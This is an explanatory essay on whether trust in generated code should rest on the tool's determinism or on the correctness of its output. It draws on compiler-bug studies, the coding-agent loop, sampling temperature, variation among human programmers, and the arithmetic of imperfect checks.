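# Stochastic coding agents and deterministic code generators: should trust rest on the tool or on its output?

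## What deterministic and stochastic code tools do

Programmers have used software to write software since the 1950s. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor executes. Other tools fill in templates or translate diagrams into code. All of these tools follow fixed rules, and engineers expect the same input to give the same output every time. Coding agents, which came into wide use in 2025, instead take a request in ordinary English and use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) to produce the code. The model generates the code piece by piece, usually with some randomness in each choice, so two runs on the same request can give different programs.

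Engineers disagree about how much that should matter to someone who has to rely on the code. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what the tools do and how "deterministic", "predictable" and "correct" differ in meaning.

### Tools that follow fixed rules

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Given the C function `int twice(int x) { return x * 2; }`, a typical compiler for a desktop processor emits two instructions, one that adds x to itself and one that returns the result. The C standard defines what `x * 2` means, but the compiler's writers can choose any instructions that have that effect.

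A template generator is a simpler tool that copies a text and fills in its blanks. Given the template `class {{Name}} {}` and the word `Invoice`, it produces `class Invoice {}`. Web developers use such generators to avoid typing the same few dozen files at the start of every project.

A model-based generator writes code from a diagram or other formal description of a system (the "model", which is unrelated to language models). An engineer designing a speed controller might draw a box marked "gain 2" between an input u and an output y, and the generator writes the C line `y = 2.0 * u;`. Car and aircraft makers use these tools so that the people who understand the controller can work on the diagram instead of the C code.

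All three are deterministic generators, which turn a formal input into code by fixed rules. "The same input" here means the same source file, tool version, settings and libraries. A new release of a compiler may well emit different instructions for `twice`.

Other engineers do not work with machinery this repeatable. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025), a veteran writer on software design, points out that structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they cannot measure, and that process engineers allow for workers who forget things. He recalls hearing early in his career that digital electronics was unique in having no concept of tolerances. He suggests that with language models, software engineers may have to start working with tolerances too.

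### The loop inside a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

When the user types a request, the harness adds it to the end of a much longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions for the model, a list of the tools it may call, the rules on which folders it may write to, any guidance from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. The model continues this text with either a closing message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints a file. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt,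 and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. It stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, and by then the main product is usually the set of files that changed on the user's machine.

So the request is only a small part of the input. Two colleagues who type the same sentence in different folders send the model different prompts, and some of the difference between their results is not due to chance. Conventional code in the harness can also add variation, with no language model involved. Bolin describes a bug in an early version of Codex's support for external tools. The harness failed to list the tools in a consistent order, so the prompt could change when nothing relevant had changed.

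The model's output at each step also becomes part of its input at the next, so a small early difference, such as which file it opens first, can cause two runs to diverge.

The turn ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the code works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review of how to test and operate these systems, reports on 1,750 recorded runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found the task solved in 44% of them.

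### How a language model picks the next token

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as `<=`. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a better fit with the text so far. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats for the next position.

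The main setting in the conversion from scores to probabilities is the temperature, T. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where e is about 2.718. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scaled scores, so the highest-scoring token is chosen more often, while raising T gives the other tokens a better chance.

Suppose a model is writing a program to add up a list of n prices. Most languages number the items of a list from 0, so the last price sits at position n − 1. The finished loop should look like this:

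```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The model has written `while i`, and the only likely next tokens are `<` ("less than") and `<=` ("less than or equal"). The score for `<` is one unit higher. At temperature 1 the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so `<` has a 73% chance and `<=` has a 27% chance. At temperature 0.5 the gap doubles to two units, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, and the chances are 88% and 12%. At temperature 2 they are 62% and 38%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the chance of `<` approaches 100%. At 0 the software picks the highest-scoring token, although the output of hosted models can still vary because of how their servers do the arithmetic.

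A gap of one unit is narrow, and a good model would probably have a wider one for a loop this familiar. With a gap of five units, the chance of `<=` at temperature 1 falls below 1%. But a large program contains many choices, and some will have narrow gaps.

If the draw gives `<=`, the line becomes `while i <= n` and the program has a boundary bug. With three prices, at positions 0, 1 and 2, the loop runs a fourth time and tries to read position 3, which does not exist. In Python the program stops with an error message, but the equivalent program in C may read whatever is next in memory and add it to the total without reporting an error.

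The model can still avoid a bug after drawing the unlikely token. If it continues with `n - 1`, the condition becomes `i <= n - 1`, which is equivalent to `i < n` for whole numbers. An agent can also fix the bug after running the code. When it runs the Python version, the error message is added to its prompt, which makes the model much more likely to produce the right condition on the next attempt. The C version may not produce an error message.

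The highest-scoring option can also be wrong. In a program that prints invoices numbered 1 to n, starting from `i = 1`, `while i <= n` is right and `while i < n` leaves out the last invoice. A model that still scored `<` one unit higher than `<=` would write the bug 73% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

### Deterministic, predictable, correct

A tool is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input, and *stochastic* if its output for the same input varies by chance. Both terms describe how the tool behaves, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

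A result is *predictable* if a user can say in advance what it will do, accurately enough to rely on the prediction. Determinism doesn't guarantee this, as the standard examples of a casino and the weather show.

Each spin of a roulette wheel is random, but a casino's takings over a year are fairly predictable. On a wheel with 37 pockets, one of them the zero, the casino keeps on average 1/37 of every bet on red, or 2.7%. Over a million such bets of one euro, it can expect to take about 27,000 euros, and about 95 times in 100 the actual figure will fall between 25,000 and 29,000. The weather, by contrast, follows physical laws that are deterministic for practical purposes, yet small errors in measuring today's conditions grow until a forecast for three weeks ahead is nearly worthless. Forecasts have improved over the decades because the instruments, computer models and computers improved.

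Compilers follow rules, but their behaviour can still be somewhat hard to predict. Some will recognise a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2, so a program that should have taken a million steps takes a handful. The compiler does this every time, yet most programmers who wrote such a loop would never guess it. They can still predict the total, which is the part they care about.

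The casino comparison makes the failure rate of coding agents seem easier to know than it is. A casino can calculate its roulette odds by counting the pockets on the wheel, but people have to measure how often an agent fails, and a rate measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

A *specification* states what a program must do, and a program is *correct* if it meets the specification on every input the specification covers. For example, the specification "Return the same items in ascending order" covers every list, including the empty one. A sorting program that fails only on the empty list is therefore incorrect, however rarely that list turns up. The same standard applies whether a compiler, an agent or a person produced the program.

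The *error rate* is the share of tasks, programs or runs with a wrong result. Which of the three is counted can make a large difference. The model in Jarmak's figures that finished every trial and solved 44% had an error rate of 56%, counted by runs. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times. The first always fails on one task and always succeeds on the other nine, while the second fails once on every task. Both have an error rate of 10% by runs, but a user could learn to avoid giving the first agent the task it cannot do, while the second may fail on any task.

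### The tool, the stored code and the running program

Determinism can be a property of three separate things: the tool that produces the code, the saved code, and the program when it runs. One may be deterministic when another is not.

Suppose an agent writes the price-adding loop. The agent is stochastic, so another run might have produced different text. But once the programmer saves the file, the text stays the same until somebody edits it, and the program gives the same total for the same prices every time. Chance affected only the writing of the code. If the agent happened to write the faulty `i <= n`, the 27% probability of that choice no longer matters, because the loop will go past the end of the list every time the program runs.

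Because of this distinction, Fowler warns against asking a language model for an answer that ordinary software can calculate deterministically, but sees no harm in asking it for code that does the calculation. If a model adds up columns of figures directly, every total is subject to chance, whereas if it writes a program to add them up, only the writing of the program is, and the programmer can examine the code before anybody uses it. Fowler would still ask for the code more than once and compare the answers, since the differences are informative.

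The code stays fixed only if people store it. A team that kept only its prompts and had an agent regenerate the program from them would get new code with each build, even if the prompts never changed, because of the randomness in the agent.

A deterministic tool can also produce a stochastic program. If a programmer writes a program that rolls dice, a deterministic compiler will compile it, and the program's results will vary as intended. A password generator also needs to vary its output, because it would be useless if it gave everyone the same password. Some programs vary unintentionally, for instance when two parts run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. A compiler can translate such a program faithfully and preserve the fault.

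Determinism and correctness therefore give four combinations. The examples below all concern the tool, and all use the loop that adds up n prices.

| | The code is correct | The code is not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic tool** | A template generator whose template contains `i < n`. Every program it produces has a sound loop. | The same generator after somebody types `i <= n` into the template. Every program it produces has the same fault. |
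| **Stochastic tool** | An agent that writes `i < n` on one run and `i <= n - 1` on the next. The texts differ and the totals agree. | An agent that writes `i <= n` on some of its runs and finishes without running the code. |

### How much code agents write

The most detailed figures come from the companies that build the models, which are also the heaviest users and have an interest in the result. Anthropic develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The count covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The remainder includes code from automatic generators, so the company still uses the older kind of tool alongside the new one. Anthropic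 also cautions that lines of code measure quantity and are a poor measure of quality.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day by September, often several at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a looser test than "generated", and nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

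Engineers hold roughly three positions on when to trust code from stochastic tools. The first is that trust belongs to deterministic tools, because an engineer can examine a fixed set of rules once and then rely on it, whereas an agent's output can differ on every run and has to be checked each time. The second is that human programmers are unpredictable too, and that only the correctness of the finished code matters. The third is that randomness is a distraction, because an English prompt, unlike a line of C, has no defined meaning, so even an agent that gave the same answer every time would have no exact meaning to implement.

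## The case for trusting only deterministic tools

Engineers usually make this case in reply to an analogy with earlier changes of programming language. Programmers once wrote assembly language, in which each line stands for one machine instruction. Most later moved to C, and many then moved to Python, giving up some control over detail each time. Some enthusiasts for coding agents say that English is the next step, and that programmers who still want to read the code resemble the assembly programmers who distrusted C. An engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits heard this from several people at an industry summit in New York, and replied in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published in December 2025.

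### Four versions of the argument

Trail of Bits rests its case on semantic preservation, the property that a translated program behaves as its source program specifies. A compiler may choose its own instructions, but if it changes what the program does, everyone agrees that it has a bug. Language models have no such guarantee. A request to "add error handling to this function" could mean catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log, and the model may choose differently on each run. Trail of Bits also points out that an update to the model can change the result even at temperature 0.

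Determinism and semantic preservation are different properties, though the post treats them almost as one. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) defines correct compilation without reference to determinism. Let P(x) be the set of results that the source program may produce on input x under the rules of its language, and let T(x) be the set that the compiled program may produce. The compilation is correct on x if T(x) ⊆ P(x), meaning that the compiled program never does anything the source program does not permit. This does not require the compiler to emit the same instructions every time, so a compiler that picked at random among correct translations would satisfy the definition.

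Fowler is more concerned with repeatability. In *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* (2025), he recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs each time. He cannot store a prompt in git, the standard system for keeping versions of source code, and expect the same behaviour whenever he runs it. Repeatability helped him even when the Fortran was wrong, because the program did not change while he looked for the fault. Stored code from an agent does not change either, so his remark applies mainly to teams that keep only their prompts.

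In *LLMs Are Not a Higher Level of Abstraction*, the blogger lelanthran (2026) describes every earlier step up in abstraction as a function, f(x) → y, in which a given source text x always yields the same artifact y. A prompt has only a chance of yielding y, and may also yield things nobody requested. If a programmer asks for a to-do list application and tests that it keeps a to-do list, the tests can pass even if, to use lelanthran's example, the program also exposes the programmer's credentials to the internet.

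Code that an agent adds without being asked is a danger, but the danger has little to do with randomness. An agent that added the same security hole on every run would be deterministic, and the same tests would miss it.

Pike (2025), in *AI Won't Eat Compilers*, argues against a narrower idea, that a language model could take over the compiler's job. First, a compiler has to be far more reliable than a language model. It also needs much less computing power. Pike's laptop compiles the Lua language's roughly 20,000 lines of code in about 35 seconds of processor time, with no data centre involved. Finally, when a compiled program crashes or runs slowly, engineers can look for the cause one stage at a time, because a compiler consists of many small steps with defined inputs and outputs, whereas a language model has no comparable stages to inspect.

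Pike concludes that 99.9% reliability would be useless and that a compiler must fail well under once in a billion uses, because software companies rebuild their programs automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. He cites a 2023 report from GitHub of 15,000 build jobs an hour and suspects that the largest companies run several million a day. At three million builds a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would produce 3,000 bad builds daily, while one in a billion would produce about one a year.

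That standard applies to a tool whose output nobody reads. Pike expects language models to help write and improve software, including compilers, and does not say that each piece of code they write must meet the same standard.

### Which steps need determinism

None of the four writers sets the argument out in steps, but together they come to something like this:

1. An engineer can test a repeatable tool once and rely on it afterwards.
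2. When a repeatable tool goes wrong, its maintainers can make the fault happen again, find the cause and remove it.
3. Engineers can stack repeatable tools in layers, because whoever builds one layer knows what the layer below will do.
4. Compilers and other deterministic generators are repeatable, and coding agents are not.
5. Engineers can therefore use a compiler's output without reading it, but must check an agent's output every time.

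The claim about testing is fully true only when the input stays the same. A team that rebuilds an unchanged program with an unchanged compiler gets the code it has already tested. But programmers mostly compile code that is new or has just changed, and for that code the earlier tests are only evidence from similar cases.

The arithmetic for estimating how often a deterministic tool will fail on new inputs is the same as for a stochastic one. If a tool fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which drops to about 5% when n reaches 3/p. So after 3,000 clean tests, a tester can be fairly confident that the tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble the work it will do. Supporting Pike's figure of one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests.

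Compilers have an advantage here because of their rules. A compiler that turns `x * 2` into an addition applies one rule to every program that contains the expression, so an engineer who has checked the rule has checked all of those cases. A language model at temperature 0 might give the same answer to the same prompt every time and still write a quite different program when somebody rewords the prompt, so repeatability alone would not let a tester generalise from one prompt to the next.

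Determinism matters more for reproducing faults. A compiler that mistranslates a program will do so every time, so one run after a repair shows whether the repair worked. If an agent makes a certain mistake on 10% of its runs, an engineer has to run it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and about as many times again to be reasonably sure that a change in its instructions has helped. Reproducing and fixing faults is therefore slower and more expensive with an agent, though still possible.

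Faults in a stochastic agent are hard to reproduce, but a fault in the code it has saved is as easy to reproduce as any other. Debugging can also be hard with a deterministic compiler. Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes a compiler error that put a race condition into the generated code, a fault that appears only when two events happen in a particular order. Cloudflare handles 84 million web requests a second and credits the discovery to that scale.

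Layers can be built on a random component if its error rate is low enough or its errors are obvious when they occur. The acceptable error rate can be very low. Pike notes that a compiler's optimizer, the part that makes programs faster, may contain dozens or hundreds of passes, each working on the output of the one before. If each of 100 passes were right 99.9% of the time and their errors were independent, about one program in ten would come out wrong. To keep the failure rate of the whole chain to one in a billion uses, each pass could fail only once in a hundred billion.

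On the forum Hacker News, readers of lelanthran's post argued about the other condition. One pointed out that mobile networks lose data packets at random, yet programmers build dependable websites on top of them. Another answered that the software detects a missing packet and requests it again, whereas a language model's mistake can be code that compiles cleanly and does the wrong thing. The next layer of software often can't detect that kind of mistake. This seems to me the better objection to stacking software on agents, and it would apply just as much to an agent that made the same undetected mistake every time.

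So only two of the benefits strictly require determinism. First, the same source always produces the same program, which also lets outsiders confirm that a published program came from its published source. Second, engineers can reproduce a fault in the tool on demand. The other benefits depend on a very low error rate, on errors that somebody will notice, or on rules that an engineer can inspect.

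### Two cases from Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits supports its argument with two examples of language models going wrong. In one, the engineer asked three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) to translate a short C function into Python:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two versions differ at one input, though they look equivalent. On most machines, the largest value a C `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that number causes an overflow, and the C standard leaves the result undefined, so the program may do anything. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. No model's output mentioned the difference.

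Three models from three companies produced the same line, so chance did not cause it. The agreement suggests that each model scored the line far above the alternatives and would have produced it even without randomness. A rule-based translator whose author forgot about overflow would also write that line every time.

It is not even clear that the translation is wrong. It is correct by the definition that Marcozzi and colleagues use, because the two functions agree on every input where C defines the result, and C permits anything on overflow, including Python's answer. The translation may still lose behaviour that the programmer relied on but the standard did not promise. Perhaps their compiler wrapped the result round to a large negative number and another part of the program expected that. Trail of Bits itself says that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what the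 programmer had in mind, and that would also hold for a deterministic translator or a human.

Compilers do not treat overflow consistently either. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that several leading compilers of the time treated `x + 1 > x` as always true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer, which would make the comparison false. The C standard allows this because it sets no requirements for what happens in this case.

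The other example involves Vendetect, a program the same engineer had written to find code copied between repositories. A developer who suspected that a new project contained code stolen from them ran Vendetect, and it crashed. When the developer asked for help, Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function that called itself recursively, and submitted a long patch that replaced the recursion with a loop. Recursion that goes too deep can crash a Python program, so the diagnosis was plausible, and the patch stopped the crash.

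But Vendetect's output was now empty and its tests failed. The engineer restored the old code and traced the original error to the developer's own repository, which contained two files whose names differed only in the capitalization of the first letter. The Mac's file system treats such names as the same by default, so git gave an error, which Vendetect reported with an alarming list of function calls. The recursive function had been fine, because its inputs never took it more than a few levels deep.

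Nobody repeated the request, so we don't know how often Claude would have made the same mistake. Trail of Bits attributes the failure to missing context, specifically the recursion limit and the file system quirk, and compares Claude to a person on their first day with unfamiliar code. The example is good evidence that the disappearance of a crash proves very little about a patch, but weaker evidence about randomness. Vendetect's existing tests would also have shown that the patch had broken something if anyone had run them before submitting it.

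### Bugs in deterministic compilers

Deterministic tools are sometimes wrong too, which is the obvious objection to trusting only them. The best-known evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who spent three years testing C compilers with a program called Csmith.

Csmith writes random C programs, each of which ends by printing a single number calculated from its variables. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the numbers. If two numbers differ, at least one compiler has made an error, and with three or more compilers the majority shows which is probably wrong. This works only if every program has exactly one correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and avoids depending on the 52 cases where the standard permits more than one behaviour. The method also relies on the compilers being deterministic,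 so it is a small example of the benefits that the argument describes.

The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 groups of compiler developers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source C compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of theirs the highest priority, which means the bug holds up a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, although the errors in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, were outside the proved parts.

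One of the bugs affected a function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, a comparison that a beginner could check. The two numbers were stored in slightly different types. When compiled with the version of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux, the function returned true, even with all optimisation switched off.

Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through a series of GCC and LLVM versions. The worst version gave wrong results in 7.5% of tests and the best in 0.0002%, or about two in a million. Even the best figure is some 2,000 times Pike's limit. These programs combine language features in ways that people rarely do, so the figures can't be used as failure rates for ordinary work. But they do show that well-regarded compilers can be wrong quite often on unusual input, and that determinism did not prevent these errors.

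Compilers still have such bugs. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, used a small language model to turn code from 146 open-source projects into more than half a million short functions. Ordinary software then checked the functions and combined them into large programs, which the researchers compiled with GCC and LLVM at five levels of optimisation. They reported 66 bugs, including 30 miscompilations, where the compiler silently produces wrong code. One miscompilation came from GCC code that had been there since at least 2006. For almost twenty years, an engineer whose program triggered that fault would have got the same wrong code each time they compiled it.

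The number of known miscompilations keeps growing. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) found that LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 between July 2024 and September 2026, more than one a week, counting only those that could plausibly affect Rust programs.

### Rare, reproducible and fixed for everyone

Defenders of compilers reply that these bugs rarely harm anybody, that they are reproducible, and that one repair serves all users.

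There is good evidence that miscompilations are rare in practice. When Ni and Li compiled their short functions one at a time, before combining them, they found no bugs. Marcozzi and colleagues took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed and studied their effect on 309 software packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with more than 10 million lines of code in total. They built the packages with and without each bug and ran the packages' own tests on the builds that differed. The bugs caused three test failures in all. The researchers also examined some of the altered machine code by hand and found that it either behaved the same or would go wrong only in very specific circumstances.

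Tan and colleagues got a similar result with newer bugs. They built 13 programs from 10 Rust projects with a faulty compiler and again with the repaired version. In 447 of the 552 comparisons, the two compilers produced identical files, so no input could have revealed a difference. In another nine, only the layout differed, and in the remaining 96, the two versions of the program agreed on every input the researchers ran. Tests can miss differences, so the 96 are weaker evidence than the 447, but both studies suggest that these bugs pose little risk to a programmer writing ordinary code.

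Fixing a compiler also helps more programs than fixing an agent's code. Once the developers correct the faulty rule, every program compiled with the new version benefits. Ni and Li report that developers had already fixed 56 of their 66 bugs. When a programmer corrects an agent's code, only that program benefits. The team can add a warning to the agent's standing instructions, but that only makes the mistake less likely next time.

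Repairing a compiler bug may take a while, though. Zhong (2025), in *Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development*, collected 644 changes to software projects in which programmers mentioned a specific GCC or LLVM bug, often because they were working around it. Developers had fixed fewer than half of these bugs, and most of the fixes had taken months or years. The sample probably leans towards slow repairs, since programmers don't need to work around a bug that has already been fixed. Most of the workarounds were ten to twenty lines long, but one project had to change 343 files.

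Many of the compiler bugs that programmers meet are at least visible. In a related study of 219 such changes, *From Bug Reports to Workarounds*, He and Zhong (2025) found that 29% involved misleading compiler messages, another 29% involved the compiler rejecting a valid program, and 23% involved the compiler producing wrong code. Programmers notice a rejection at once, but they may take a long time to suspect that the compiler has produced wrong code.

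Of the three parts of the reply, the rarity of errors matters most to someone who uses a compiler's output without reading it. Reproducibility helps the people who have to find and fix a bug, but a user whose accounts are wrong because of a miscompilation gains nothing from the error being repeatable. A stochastic tool can also have a low error rate. Engineers trust compilers largely because decades of use and testing have shown that they seldom fail on ordinary code. Agents have no comparable record, so there is good reason to check their work now, but this doesn't show that they could never earn the same trust.

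Trail of Bits reaches much the same conclusion. Its post opens with determinism, but later says that a language model's error rate should ideally be below a human's. In December 2025 its engineer thought that models were "not even close". Until they are, the post recommends treating their code like that of a junior developer new to the project, with a thorough review and tests before anyone merges it. Beating a human's error rate is a far looser standard than Pike's one in a billion, which no human programmer could meet, and an agent could satisfy it while producing different code on every run.

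## The case for judging the code and not its author

Trail of Bits advises treating an agent's code like a junior developer's, which suggests comparing agents with people instead of compilers. Someone who hires a programmer to build a booking system can't predict what the code will look like, how long it will take or where the first bugs will turn up. Another programmer would build a different system, and the same programmer might well build it differently a year later. Customers have always dealt with this by trying the system out, comparing it with what they ordered and sending it back if it doesn't work. Even aviation's software rules mostly set objectives and leave the methods to the developer.

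In *LLM-assisted coding is not deterministic. Does it matter?*, the blogger vrypan (2026) applies this to agents. There may be good reasons to keep an agent away from a piece of code, but vrypan thinks its randomness is a weak one, because people are not deterministic either and users need predictability rather than determinism. If a team knows, say, that an agent's work gets worse after 10,000 tokens, it can plan for that, much as a manager would be wary of code that somebody wrote in their twentieth hour of work.

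Vivek Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, describes engineering as making reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Ordinary computers already vary from one run to the next. The order in which simultaneous parts of a program run can change, and so can the time when the system clears unused memory. Programmers still get dependable results. Haldar would handle language models the same way, with clear specifications, tests, and feedback from failures. Code suits this approach because anyone can run it and quickly see whether it does what they wanted.

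### How much human programmers vary

Researchers seldom have the money to order the same program several times, but Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) did so for *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, needed a web-based system to keep track of its software engineering studies. It requested bids from 81 consultancies, received 35, and hired four of the firms to build the whole system independently from the same 11-page specification, for about 130,000 euros in total.

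The researchers kept the conditions as similar as they could. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and the developers had at least three years of training and three years of experience. All four teams used Java, the same database software and similar tools. They worked in parallel and dealt with the same people at Simula.

The highest price was 6.4 times the lowest. The researchers counted the defects found once the systems were in use, giving each level of severity twice the weight of the level below. The weighted totals ranged from 10 to 31, and only one defect appeared in more than one system. The researchers also had 18 people carry out tasks on all four systems, and they asked two outside experts how easy the code would be to maintain.

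| Company, from cheapest to most expensive | Reliability | Usability | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| A | Good | Good | Good |
| B | Good | Fair | Poor |
| D | Fair | Good | Good |

A customer could not have predicted these results from the prices. Company B had more money and time than Company A but delivered a system that was harder to use and maintain. Usability varied least of the three qualities, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because the specification described it more clearly than reliability or maintainability.

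The size of the gaps between these companies is a poor guide to contractors in general, because four is a small sample and the researchers picked them partly for their large differences in price. Still, four qualified teams read the same text and wrote substantially different programs with mostly different faults. Simula tested each program before accepting it, and all four had been in use for two years when the paper was written.

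Individual programmers differ too. Anda and colleagues calculated how much working time varied among 80 people's versions of one small program, using data from an earlier comparison of programming languages. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 15% larger than the average. Some of this variation came from the choice of language, but among the C versions alone the standard deviation was still nearly half the average.

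One person's performance also varies. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, used data from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, and found that most of the differences came from a few very low performances. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) reports another of Nichols's results from the same data, that a developer who is productive on one task is not necessarily productive on another. These figures describe speed, not correctness, but they still count against the idea that a good programmer produces uniform work.

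Determinism can't be necessary for trust, because banks, hospitals and airlines have long relied on code written by people, who aren't deterministic. It doesn't follow that agents are as reliable as people. A learner and a bus driver with thirty years' experience both brake at a slightly different point each time, but they aren't equally safe. A Hacker News user who defended the comparison with people gave the example of assigning a bug to a colleague. The user couldn't predict the exact repair, but for many bugs could count on getting one, and knew roughly how the colleague would go about it. That confidence comes from experience with the colleague, so confidence in an agent would need its own evidence, from measuring how often agents and people make mistakes.

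### After the code is saved

Saved code stays the same even if a random process wrote it. Git labels each version with an identifier calculated from its contents, so a team can confirm that the code it tested is the code it is about to release. A test that version passed yesterday is still evidence about it today, and a year of trouble-free use is stronger evidence than a week, whoever or whatever wrote the program.

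Another Hacker News user thought that agents were not comparable to compilers because "you still deliver code in the end." Programmers who use a compiler keep the source and can discard the machine code, since they can always compile it again, whereas programmers who use an agent usually discard the conversation and keep the code.

Most programs soon change, though. Each time an agent changes one, it may break something that worked, and the old evidence no longer covers the parts that the change affects. Human maintainers also break things, which is why teams rerun old tests after each change. A program that an agent changes every day exposes its users to the agent's randomness far more often than one that an agent wrote once and nobody has changed since.

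### How a network recovers lost data

Mobile networks are the usual example of unreliable parts producing a reliable result. TCP, a widely used protocol, resends data lost to radio interference and congestion.

The sending computer divides the data into packets. It numbers the data so that the receiver can put it back in order, and adds to each packet a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and throws the packet away if the result differs. If the checksum matches, the receiver sends an acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender sends the same data again.

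Suppose the network loses one packet in ten, at random. The chance of losing the same packet twice in a row is one in a hundred, and the chance of losing it six times in a row is one in a million. On average, the sender transmits each packet about 1.1 times, so resending lost packets makes a poor connection very reliable with about 11% more traffic.

This works when the computers can detect almost every error without understanding the data, and when another attempt takes little time. Agents often meet the second condition, since retrying a small task may take minutes. Detecting errors is much harder. A checksum shows whether a copy matches its original, but a newly written program has no original, only a description of what somebody wants it to do. One Hacker News user made the same objection, saying that checking whether a packet has arrived intact is trivial compared with checking whether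 a model's output is right.

Haldar cites a classic paper on networks, "End-to-end Arguments in System Design", which argues that checks along the route cannot replace a check by the programs at the two ends. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to check the finished program as it does its actual job. A tidy plan or plausible explanation from the agent along the way would not replace that check.

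Another way to live with unreliable parts is to leave a safety margin. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler says his wife, a structural engineer, adds more than the mathematics requires because she has to design for the worst case. He fears that software teams will "skate too close to the edge" with language models and that some will have noticeable crashes, particularly in security.

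The comparison with structural engineering is hard to apply to code. If a beam is 20% stronger than it needs to be, it will hold even when the wood is a little weaker than expected. Code can't be given extra strength in this way, because a mistake as small as writing `<=` instead of `<` in a loop can make the result wrong. Software engineers have to put their margins around the code, for example by keeping backups, releasing a change to a few users first, or denying a program access to anything it doesn't need. Fowler's wife, he notes, mostly knows the properties of wood, concrete and steel, but nobody has comparable tables for agents.

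### Errors that pass the checks

Coding errors, unlike lost packets, often go undetected. Defenders of the network analogy can fairly reply that this was a problem long before agents, but their argument then depends entirely on how good the checks are.

Some arithmetic shows how much. Let c be the chance that one attempt at a program is correct, and m the chance that the checks miss the fault in a wrong one. Assume that the checks never reject correct code, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that the agent tries again until something passes. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

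(1 − c)m / (c + (1 − c)m).

| | Checks miss 1 wrong program in 10 | Checks miss 1 wrong program in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Author is right half the time** | 9% of accepted programs are wrong | 1% |
| **Author is right nine times in ten** | 1% | 0.1% |

Further attempts don't improve these figures, because the process stops at the first program that passes, even if that program is wrong. The network's retries work so well because m is tiny there. If m is one in ten and an agent gets half its programs right, about one in eleven of the programs it delivers will be faulty.

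The table also shows that the author still matters when the checks are imperfect, since a better author means fewer faults among the programs that pass. If the checks were perfect, m would be zero and the author would make no difference to the accepted code. With imperfect checks, it is reasonable to look harder at code from a source with a bad record, as employers do with a newcomer's work. Better checks can make up for a worse author, though. In the table, an author who is right half the time and faces the stricter checks does about as well as one who is right nine times in ten and faces the weaker ones.

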